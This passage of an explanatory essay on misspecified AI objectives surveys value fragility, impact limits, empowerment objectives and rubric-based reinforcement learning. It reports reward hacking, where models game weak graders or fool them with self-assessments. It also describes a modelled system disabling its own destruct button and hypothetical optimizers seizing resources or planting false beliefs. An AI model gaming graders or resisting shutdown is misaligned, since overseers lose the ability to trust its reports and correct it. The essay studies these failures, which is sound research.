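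Both theorems concern what happens when optimization runs to completion, and they don't establish how soon the harm begins. In the table, the site is better off than at the start until the proxy score reaches 14, almost 99 per cent of the way from 2 to 14.14. A system that took from wellbeing first or wasted resources could do harm much earlier.

### The case that value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful enough AI system will reach the harmful stage, and that we could lose nearly everything because of one omission. In *Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009), he imagines an AI system with almost all human values but not the dislike of repetition. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another system might value the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made discoveries and helped friends without doing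 either. A third might value real discoveries but not conscious experience, and make them with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

In each case, the system has most of the list right. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every omission would be so costly, only that more than one could be. His examples also depend on the objectives interacting strongly. On the website, the attributes add up, so losing two of them still leaves the value of the other two. If their values multiplied, a single zero would make the total zero. A future full of discoveries that nobody experiences seems closer to the multiplying case, so an additive rule that looks adequate for ordinary trade-offs may fail badly here.

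*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) cites Stuart Russell's point that an optimizer will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Its example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal for an AI system that learns to recognise happy faces, voices and gestures, and acts to produce as many as possible. Nearly everything that has ever looked happy in this way has been a person of ordinary size, but the system could produce the largest number by making tiny puppets that need few resources. The goal doesn't include size or moral worth, so the system would set both at whatever level allows the highest count.

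If the designers banned puppets, the system might drug people instead, and if they banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Each ban rules out one method, but the system keeps searching for the highest count. A list can also omit features that its writers never imagined. When Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal, the algorithm turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. Bird and Layzell had not thought of nearby machines as part of the problem.

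### Reasons to expect less damage

Many things come about in large quantities without anyone aiming for them. A commenter on *On the fragility of values* gives carbon dioxide as an example. The post argues that values are fragile when people first define them but fairly robust once fully spelled out. That fits the website, where doubling two of the weights lowered the score by 1 point and leaving out two attributes lowered it by almost 6.

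The council already relied on this kind of link when it left patients' recovery off its list, because short waits and open wards both help people recover. The commenter also points out that leaving out something people want only as a means makes no difference, since a system that pursues the end will pursue the means where it's useful. So the council lost nothing by dropping "hire more emergency doctors" from its list.

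A listed objective may be linked to an omitted one among ordinary plans but not among the plans that an optimizer finds. The council measures waits by how long patients take to see a doctor, so a hospital could meet the target by having a doctor greet each patient for thirty seconds. Waits would be short, but fewer patients would recover. Objectives also tend to conflict among the best plans. After the council discarded every plan that was worse than another in all respects, choosing between the remaining plans meant giving up some of one objective to get more of another. A link is more reliable if the listed objective can't be met without the omitted one, as when a hospital can't keep a ward open without nurses.

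Another reply is that real systems don't optimize to the limit. A planner that compares ten proposals from hospital managers probably won't find one that ruins something everyone forgot to mention, because the managers wouldn't have proposed it. Soares calls limited optimization a promising subject for research but doesn't pursue it. This reply depends on which systems people choose to build, so it weakens as planners search through more plans.

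Language models give another reason to worry less about omitted objectives, because they can judge outcomes that nobody listed. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Yudkowsky and Soares, used to think it would be hard to write down a function that values outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person. By 2023, people could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. Barnett concludes that this part of the problem is easier than those researchers expected. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answer, or that the rest of alignment is easy.

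The researchers usually respond that they never doubted a capable AI system would understand human values, and that the hard part is getting it to act on them. Barnett answers that they treated these as two separate difficulties. In a 2017 talk, for example, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. He explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about.

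Critics also ask what an AI judge adds, since designers could already ask people. One answer is that a model can judge thousands of plans that no panel would have time to read. If the council gave the model the full text of the pay-cut plan, it would very likely object, even though pay isn't on the list. Spotting a problem in a specific plan is easier than writing a complete list in advance, which people and language models both do badly.

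The more serious objection is that even a judge that agrees with people about almost every ordinary plan will make some mistakes, and the harder a system optimizes the judge's score, the more likely it is to find them. Barnett's argument therefore supports using a language model to check another process's plans for omissions. It gives much less support to making the model's approval the goal of an unlimited search.

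### Why a longer list isn't always safer

Omitting objectives can do great harm, but adding one that looks good can also be harmful, and not only because it may count the same benefit twice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that rewarding a means even slightly for its own sake can produce the worst possible result.

Their example has three states, which could describe a hospital that applies for grants. The hospital spends most of its time waiting for a grant to open, which takes 100 days on average and earns no points. Preparing an application takes a day and loses 1 point. Submitting it brings in a grant worth 20 points the next day, and the wait begins again. An AI assistant can submit each application when it is ready, which earns 19 points every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day. It can instead prepare the same application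 forever, which loses 1 point a day.

Now suppose people like to see applications in progress, so the assistant's training gives a day of preparation +1 point instead of −1. Submitting applications then scores 21 points every 102 days, about 0.21 a day. Endless preparation scores 1 point a day, so the assistant never submits anything.

Marklund and colleagues prove three theorems:

1. In the three-state example, suppose the proxy mixes the true reward of each state with the value of what it leads to. However small the share of the second, as long as it stays above some fixed minimum, the best strategy under the proxy is the worst one in reality if the prize is large enough and opportunities are rare enough.
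2. A common way of learning rewards assumes that people choose between sequences of events by their immediate rewards. If people also consider what comes next, and compare only single steps, then with unlimited data the method learns the long-run value of each state in place of its reward. This holds in any finite environment if the comparisons connect all the states.
3. In the three-state example, learning rewards in this way leads to the worst strategy, provided that the prize is above a certain size.

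The disastrous result is proved only for the three-state example. The researchers expect it elsewhere when something valuable can't happen often and a step towards it is easy to repeat but has no value in itself. The second theorem is more general and shows that people's choices alone aren't enough to distinguish their ends from their means. The council's practice of asking why each objective matters is still useful when a machine learns the list.

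Even with a perfect list of objectives, a trained system would not follow the list perfectly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the gap between a trained model and the best possible one into three parts. The model may be unable to represent the ideal behaviour exactly, its training data is only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best settings. None of these errors can be negative, so the model fully satisfies its objective only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice. For example, an image classifier may learn to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them, and then fail to recognise an insect against a plain wall.

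Maier and colleagues also consider the gap between the stated objective and what the developers wanted. They cite other researchers' theorems showing that, under strong optimization, this gap can make the true result worse as the measured result improves. Nobody can tell in advance how much optimization will cause this, so they call for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI systems.

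The division of errors shows that some gap always exists, but not that it is large or harmful. A classifier that gets one image in a million wrong also fails to satisfy its objective. The argument that a gap leads to disaster depends on the kind of gap and on further claims about how capable systems behave, including that they tend to seek power and resist correction. Maier and colleagues think a harmful gap is the plausible default, but they don't prove it.

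### Yes-or-no goals and unlimited effort

Even a binary objective, such as keeping waits under four hours, doesn't set a natural limit, because a planner can keep raising the probability of meeting it. Suppose the planner already has a 99 per cent chance of achieving short waits. Putting another team of doctors on standby would raise the chance to 99.5 per cent, which adds at least 0.2 points. If there is money left in the budget, the extra team doesn't count against anything on the council's list, so the planner hires it. A second standby team might add another 0.1 points.

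An agent that maximises the probability of success can almost always become slightly more certain of it. The enchanted broom might keep pouring in case some water has leaked, or guard the cauldron against anyone who might empty it. For a capable AI system, extra money, computing power and control over people would help protect a goal that it had already achieved. Features that aren't on the list are sacrificed for this extra certainty, just as diversity and wellbeing were sacrificed for revenue.

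*A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023) sets out conditions for a task that doesn't encourage this. The conditions are part of Dalrymple's proposal for Safeguarded AI, which would keep a powerful AI system contained and use only plans that come with a checkable proof that they meet a specification.

1. The score has a highest and a lowest value, or is a simple yes or no, such as whether a catastrophe happened.
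2. It applies to whole histories, including the system's own actions, so that a good result can't justify any method.
3. It counts the probability of success only up to a cap, such as 98 per cent.
4. It penalises plans that take the world far from the course it would have followed without powerful AI systems.
5. The system treats human behaviour as too uncertain even for exact probabilities. Otherwise, the penalty would give it a reason to control people so that they behaved as predicted.
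6. A timer shuts the system down after a short period, which leaves little time for any power it gains to be useful.

A commenter worried that AI systems could use persuasion to drive people effectively insane, a catastrophe that would be very hard to specify. Dalrymple replied that the contained system would only argue that a plan meets its specification, and that the penalty and the uncertainty together would steer it away from plans that spread propaganda. Someone asked in a follow-up comment how the system could measure distance from the normal course of events, since every action has effects that spread unpredictably, and how it could still do its job under the penalty. Dalrymple's list gives no formula for the distance. He acknowledges that specifying the absence of a catastrophe is hard, but thinks it's easier than specifying everything people value.

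### Stopping at good enough

The cap is a form of what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of success and each further round of effort halves the risk of failure. The chance rises to 95, 97.5 and then 98.75 per cent, so a planner with a cap of 98 per cent stops after the third round, while one without a cap would never stop.

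A cap makes further effort pointless, but it doesn't rule out extreme plans. A plan that takes over the city's finances to guarantee short waits scores the same as a modest plan with a 98 per cent chance of achieving them, and the planner may find the extreme plan first. This is why Dalrymple also penalises distance from the normal course of events. The cap also depends on the planner's forecasts, so an overconfident planner may stop when the real chance is only 80 per cent.

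People also have to know what level is good enough. The website's designers would do best by stopping at a proxy score of 10, but a score of 14 would leave them no better off than at the start. They can't tell from revenue and engagement alone that 14 is worse.

### Limiting impact and revising the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies that don't require choosing a stopping point in advance. For both, they keep the condition behind their second theorem and add standard assumptions, such as that each extra unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the last and uses at least as many resources.

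The first remedy is to prevent the system from changing any omitted attribute. If the proxy values the listed attributes correctly while the others stay at their current levels, any gain in the proxy score is a real gain. On the website, however, this remedy achieves nothing if the designers list revenue and engagement, because diversity and wellbeing already use 98 of the 100 units of resources. It also requires the system to hold constant many things that nobody has told it about. Researchers have tried to approximate this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult to do reliably.

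The second remedy is for a person to check the system regularly and change the list or switch the system off. This doesn't help against the worst possible system, which could destroy a great deal of wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The paper therefore assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as much as it must to raise the listed ones.

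The person should then list the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. On the website, one more unit of resources would add about 0.5 points through revenue or engagement, but only about 0.07 through diversity or wellbeing, so moving resources towards the first two raises utility for now. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small enough change of this kind always does. The person can therefore keep raising utility by updating the list before the system moves too many resources. When all four attributes reach 5, the gains are equal and she should switch the system off.

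This works only if the system changes the world little between checks and does not interfere with the person's ability to revise the list or shut the system down. Even then, it guarantees only improvement, not the best state.

Combining the two remedies does reach the best state in the model. At each step, the person lists only the attributes that add the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the system keeps the others constant. On the website, this could take two steps:

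| List | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Engagement and wellbeing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The site reaches its best state even though neither list contains more than two attributes, but the person has to know about all four and compare their value at every step. Revising the list helps when people care about more than they can describe to a system at once, but it doesn't reveal a concern that nobody has noticed. To help find such concerns, Soares proposes systems that identify features their training data gives little information about and ask people whether those features matter. He warns that such a system might ask about wind patterns for weeks before getting to anything important.

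### Protecting goals that nobody has stated

Another approach tries to keep people able to pursue whatever they turn out to want. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective that doesn't depend on knowing anyone's actual goals. A goal is any set of states that someone might want the world to be in, and a person's power depends on how many such goals she could achieve and how reliably:

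power = log₂(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₘ²)

Each c is, roughly, the probability that she would achieve one of the m possible goals if she tried, reduced for any delay. Someone who can choose between four goals and be sure of achieving any of them has a power of 2 bits. With only two such goals she has 1 bit, and with four goals that would each succeed half the time, she has none. (Heitzig and Potham's theory allows any exponent above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice.)

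The formula for total power gives extra protection to the people who have least. Total power is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW), where W is each person's power and ξ sets how heavily inequality is penalized. Suppose that two residents have 1 bit each and ξ is 1. If one of them falls to zero, no gain for the other can restore the total. Further formulas combine total power over time and across uncertain futures, with a preference for avoiding periods and outcomes in which people have little power.

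Such a system would have a reason to protect nurses' pay even if no list of objectives included it. A plan that made a pay cut impossible to reverse would reduce the power of anyone who might want higher pay, because they could no longer achieve it. The system would have much less reason to object to a cut that was easy to reverse. The approach therefore protects people's ability to correct an omission more than it protects the omitted objective.

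Heitzig and Potham don't want the system to maximise even this measure fully, because the measure will almost certainly leave out some aspects of power that full maximisation could damage. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result as a similar problem. Instead, the system would choose actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely. It also needs an accurate model of the world, a model of how people would behave if they had different goals, and a suitable set of possible goals. Errors in any of these could make an action look empowering when it isn't.

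So far, Heitzig and Potham have analysed the objective only in small mathematical models, and they ask other researchers to look for ways it fails. In one model, the system asks people to confirm their orders because they might have made a mistake. Heitzig and Potham also expect less welcome behaviour, in which the system might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate, or gain more power for itself than for the people it was helping. In most versions of another model, the system leaves its pause button working unless people are too likely to press it or depend too heavily on the system's help, but it disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose that help. This behaviour could conflict with the remedy of revising the list, which depends on people being able to switch the system off.

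## Training AI systems on lists of objectives

Developers can train a language model on a list of objectives in much the same way as a teacher marks essays against a mark scheme. The list is called a rubric, and it consists of criteria, often yes-or-no and weighted, for judging an answer. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
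3. A formula combines these results into one number, the reward.
4. The training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

In mathematics and programming, developers reward a model when its final answer is right or its program passes the tests, which amounts to a rubric with one criterion. Longer rubrics let them train models on questions whose answers software can't check, such as requests for medical advice.

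### Scoring an answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first. A language model turned that reference answer into seven criteria.

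The table applies them to two invented answers. Answer X calculates the 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer Y recommends 150 mEq and explains why more would be dangerous, but shows no working.

| Criterion | Weight | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
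| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results correctly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says that the results call for cautious treatment | 0.3 | No | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |

The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by 5.3, the total weight of all seven. X gets 1.7/5.3 = 0.32 and Y gets 2.6/5.3 = 0.49, so training favours Y.

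X recommends more than five times the right dose and still gets about a third of the reward, because under the additive rule good arithmetic can offset dangerous advice. The algorithm also compares each answer only with the others in its batch, so if they all recommended the full dose, the model would still learn to recommend it, and only its arithmetic would improve.

The council could train its planner in the same way, with one criterion for each term in its formula. But rubrics usually grade what a model writes, not the results. A plan could earn all 100 points by explaining convincingly how the wards will stay open, even if a ward later closed. To score the results, the council would need forecasts of what each plan would cause.

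### Earlier ways of splitting the reward

Researchers were splitting the reward into parts before they began writing a separate rubric for each question. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues asked people to mark the passages of an answer that were false, irrelevant or incomplete, and trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. By changing how much each reward model counted, they could change how the language model trained with them behaved.

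In 2024, Marcus Williams's *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* used a separate model for each principle, such as factual accuracy or avoiding flattery, trained on judgements from another AI system. Williams found that this worked better than a single model of overall preference, and that the formula for combining the models' scores made little difference.

In its 2024 work on rule-based rewards, OpenAI broke safety policies into short statements that a grader could check, for example whether a refusal includes an apology or judges the user. It added a weighted score from these checks to an ordinary reward for helpfulness. When a policy changed, OpenAI could edit the statements instead of collecting new human judgements.

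### How reliably graders apply a rubric

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests language models on 5,000 medical conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 48,562 different criteria, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. GPT-4.1, a language model, grades the responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

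Physicians don't agree all that often, however. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 decisions by physicians about whether an answer met a criterion. When several physicians judged the same answer by the same criterion, they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians. (F1 counts both criteria wrongly credited and criteria wrongly rejected, and a perfect grader would score 1.)

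Better physicians or criteria would not remove most of this disagreement. Differences in the physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their decisions. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or left out information a doctor would need, but no higher when the medicine was uncertain. Adding the missing information should therefore help, though Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that this factor explains only about 3 per cent of the total variation.

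Disagreements about single criteria can add up to large differences in the final score. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, two physicians agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 items, but their total scores for an answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. On 52 conversations that also appear in OpenAI's published check of its grader, automatic graders of the English text scored between 0.667 and 0.674 for agreement with the original physicians, who scored 0.728 for agreement with one another.

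### Rubrics compared with a single score

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics improve training by changing only how the grader set the reward. They kept the starting model (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model), the training algorithm and the grader the same. Training with a rubric gave relative gains of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10.

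A smaller experiment, with about 3,500 training questions, helps to show where the gain comes from.

| What the grader had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

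A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each add about 8 points, but a rubric written from a reference answer adds only 12, so their benefits partly overlap. A stronger model than the grader wrote the rubrics, so some of the gain may come from that model's medical knowledge rather than from splitting the judgement into parts. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, which favours a model trained on rubrics. The gain on the multiple-choice test is better evidence of a general improvement, but it is much smaller.

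In the version that did best overall, the grader read the whole rubric and then gave a single rating from 1 to 10, rather than computing a weighted sum. The list was apparently more useful as guidance for an overall judgement than as a set of scores to add up.

Other parts of the design did not help either. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the score rose from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent. Removing the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9 per cent, so the less important ones did help. The benefit was 4.7 points with the smallest of four graders and 0.1 with the next smallest.

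*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for following instructions. For each of 130,000 instructions, a language model looked at answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of ways an answer could fail, weighting each item from 0 to 100. A larger model scored two new answers on every item. The score also included a program's result for items that a program could check exactly, such as whether a word appears. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average.

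For comparison, they trained the same model on the same instructions, once using the same judge without a checklist and once using Skywork, a highly rated reward model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge without checklist | Skywork | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard (wins against GPT-4) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
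| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist method improved results on every benchmark. On the fifth, IFEval, it raised the average score from 77.3 to 78.6, while every other method lowered it. On FollowBench, it helped most with conditions on the content of an answer, such as a request to consider inflation as well as growth.

One example suggests why. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the model gave a good translation in one answer and a jumble of several languages in another. Without a checklist, the judge scored both answers 100 out of 100. When it had to check whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, it scored the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

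Training on checklists gave clearly worse results than training with Skywork on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation. When the researchers started from a model without instruction training, the checklist method also did worse than imitating example answers, scoring 51.7 on FollowBench against 55.8. On a test of predicting which answer people prefer, checklist scores were right in 71.4 per cent of the safety cases, compared with 93.0 per cent for Skywork. The researchers say that their method is no substitute for safety training.

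The quality of the list mattered too. Training on checklists written from the instruction alone, without looking at possible failures, slightly lowered the IFEval average, to 76.9. Training on the average score for four fixed qualities, such as honesty and helpfulness, lowered it to 74.6.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards based on automatic checks. A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so some rubrics penalise faulty steps in mathematics even when the result is right, as the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes. The survey also cites work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

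### Exploiting the grader

A grader's random mistakes would mostly cancel out over many questions. But training reinforces any behavior that earns credit, so a model can learn to cause grading mistakes in its favor.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this happens. They trained copies of the same model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they had a panel of three frontier models check the same answers against the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

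| Grader used in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising long after the panel's scores had levelled off. HealthBench scores similarly peaked after 200 training steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong grader, HealthBench scores were still improving at the end of training. Larger models exploited the weak grader in medicine to about the same extent.

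Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three groups of similar size:

- The criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them (36.0 per cent).
- The grader inferred something that the answer never stated, or overlooked a missing reason or qualification (34.6 per cent).
- The answer mentioned the right topic or a related idea, but not the specific point (29.4 per cent).

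The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

In the bicarbonate example, a careless grader might credit Answer X for showing the steps to 780 mEq, although X never notes the lower dose. X's reward would then rise from 0.32 to 0.45, close to Y's 0.49. A grader could easily make the same error with the council's 20-point criterion for having both short waits and open wards. It would be safer to have the grader judge the two objectives separately and the formula multiply the results, as in the term 20ab.

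Some of the gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported on HealthBench may have come from exploiting the grader. They used the same model as the grader in both training and evaluation, and it is the model that Mahmoud and colleagues use as their weak grader. The multiple-choice test is less open to this problem.

### Quality that the rubric omits

Even a perfect grader would not solve the problem if the rubric was incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their panel to compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it.

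The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics assigned 90.2 per cent of their weight to what an answer should contain and 8.6 per cent to avoiding faults. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could be wrong, rambling or misleading. After training, answers met 42.5 per cent of the criteria for what to include, up from 27.6 per cent, and 49.6 per cent of the criteria for avoiding faults, down from 51.6 per cent. They also became longer and contained more false claims.

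This resembles the loss that the theorem on omitted attributes describes, though none of the neglected qualities fell to its minimum. The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of AI models, whose tastes may differ from people's, and each setting had only one training run. The link between the balance of criteria and the decline in quality is also only a correlation. But the decline appeared in both subjects and with both graders, though it was at most about half as large with the strong grader.

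Omissions from a rubric can also let a serious mistake go unpenalised. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug warning, into each of a set of medical answers written by a language model. They wrote the errors without looking at the rubrics. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample and judged in 80.3 per cent of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the altered answers often kept the same score on HealthBench and two other medical tests, and in one case a dose a hundred times too high did not noticeably change the score.

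The rubrics worked best when a criterion checked the specific fact that was wrong. In a separate test with 490 pairs of correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. Among the hardest pairs, the share that received equal scores rose from 3.6 to 39 per cent. Adding criteria for known types of error helped the rubrics catch more of them, as did checking claims against retrieved documents. However, both methods also flagged some of the original answers, and nobody can write a specific criterion for an error they haven't thought of.

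### Countermeasures

One remedy is to add a criterion that targets an observed fault. In early versions of the checklist experiment, some models learned to write an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that required a direct response without unnecessary material. He et al. (2025) also added criteria against manipulation after their models began including long assessments of their own work that fooled the grader.

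These repairs come after someone has noticed the fault. Rubrics written before training can miss problems that emerge only as the model changes, so Rezaei and colleagues (2025) write new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. This automates revising the list between checks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this method as a next step for addressing the omissions they found, but did not test it.

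*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to make exploitation harder by leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing. To measure exploitation, it compares the training grader's scores with those of a stronger grader on unfamiliar questions. It also tracks the reward on the full rubric, because a countermeasure might appear to reduce exploitation just by slowing all learning. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training, which developers could combine with random omission.

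Developers can also stop training early, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop that needs no outside grader. They show the model the rubric, let it write ten answers to a question, and compare how likely those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. In all four main runs, the signal tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak grader, it indicated a stopping point near the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward never did. However, the panel also scored answers by the rubric, so the signal gives no warning about qualities the rubric omits.

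Countermeasures are hard to test on ordinary graders because the graders' biases are unknown and mixed together. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore give a grader known biases on purpose. This lets them see when a model starts to exploit each bias and test whether an AI agent can detect that moment from the training records.

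### One model for different weights

The methods so far build one set of weights into the trained model. If a new council cared more about money, it would have to train its planner again. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this:

- Train a separate model for every set of weights, which is expensive.
- Train one model per objective and blend them, for example by averaging their internal parameters in proportion to the weights.
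- Train a single model that reads the weights as part of the request.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) takes the last approach. Each request begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the reward is the sum of the separate scores, weighted by those percentages. The council's best additive rule would become 50 per cent short waits, 40 per cent open wards and 10 per cent balanced budget. For the councillor who cares more about money, the same fitting method gives 30, 30 and 40 per cent. One planner could then serve both.

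The developers must still choose which objective weights to train the model on. Lee and colleagues found that balanced weights, such as 50 and 50, worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, a model trained mostly on balanced weights offered only a narrow range of trade-offs, and training on lopsided weights restored the range. Nobody knows in advance which pairs of objectives will need lopsided weights.

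Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the practice weights during training. In each round, it tries a sample of weights, shifts practice towards those with the lowest weighted reward, and trains the model on the new mixture. They tested it on two collections of conversations and a summarisation task, with two or three objectives. On most tasks, it gave the best set of trade-offs of any method they compared. It needed 8.95 hours of processor time, less than half as much as any alternative and about a tenth as much as training a model for each set of weights.

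A low reward does not always mean that a model needs more practice. Suppose a model scores 0.5 with one set of weights, which is the best possible score because the objectives conflict, and 0.6 with another set, where the best possible score is 0.9. The formula that Lee and colleagues use would prioritise practice on the first set, while maximum regret, which compares each score with the best possible one, would prioritise the second. MAESTRO also has the limits of linear weights.

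### Objectives that depend on the context

Letting users set the weights raises the question of which weights to allow. Lee and colleagues illustrate the 80 and 20 per cent instruction by following it with a question about how to make a bomb, and someone who wanted the recipe could ask for 100 per cent helpfulness.

Zhou and colleagues argue that before an AI system weighs objectives, it should decide from the context which ones are relevant, which are preferences it may trade against others, which are constraints, and whose interests count. The same question may be an ordinary request for information in one conversation and a threat to someone's privacy in another. They call a mistake in these decisions a failure of objective selection, and distinguish it from a lack of ability or a badly measured objective. For example, a system might estimate helpfulness and privacy perfectly and still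 treat privacy as a preference when it should be a constraint.

They also think that asking a question, admitting uncertainty, refusing or passing a case to a person should be judged on equal terms with a direct answer. In the bicarbonate case, asking for a missing blood result might be the best response, but a rubric written from a reference answer would give it almost no credit.

Zhou and colleagues support this with arguments and a proposed design, but not with results from a trained system. The rubric experiments provide some evidence for one part of it, that varying the objectives with the context helps. In both main comparisons, criteria written for each question or instruction worked better than a fixed list of general qualities.

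There is much less evidence that the priorities should vary too. Gunjal and colleagues labeled each criterion by its importance to the particular question, and the model did no worse when they removed those labels. But they combined the criteria in a weighted sum, in which no single criterion could override the rest, so the experiment does not show what would happen if an answer that recommended a dangerous dose received no reward.
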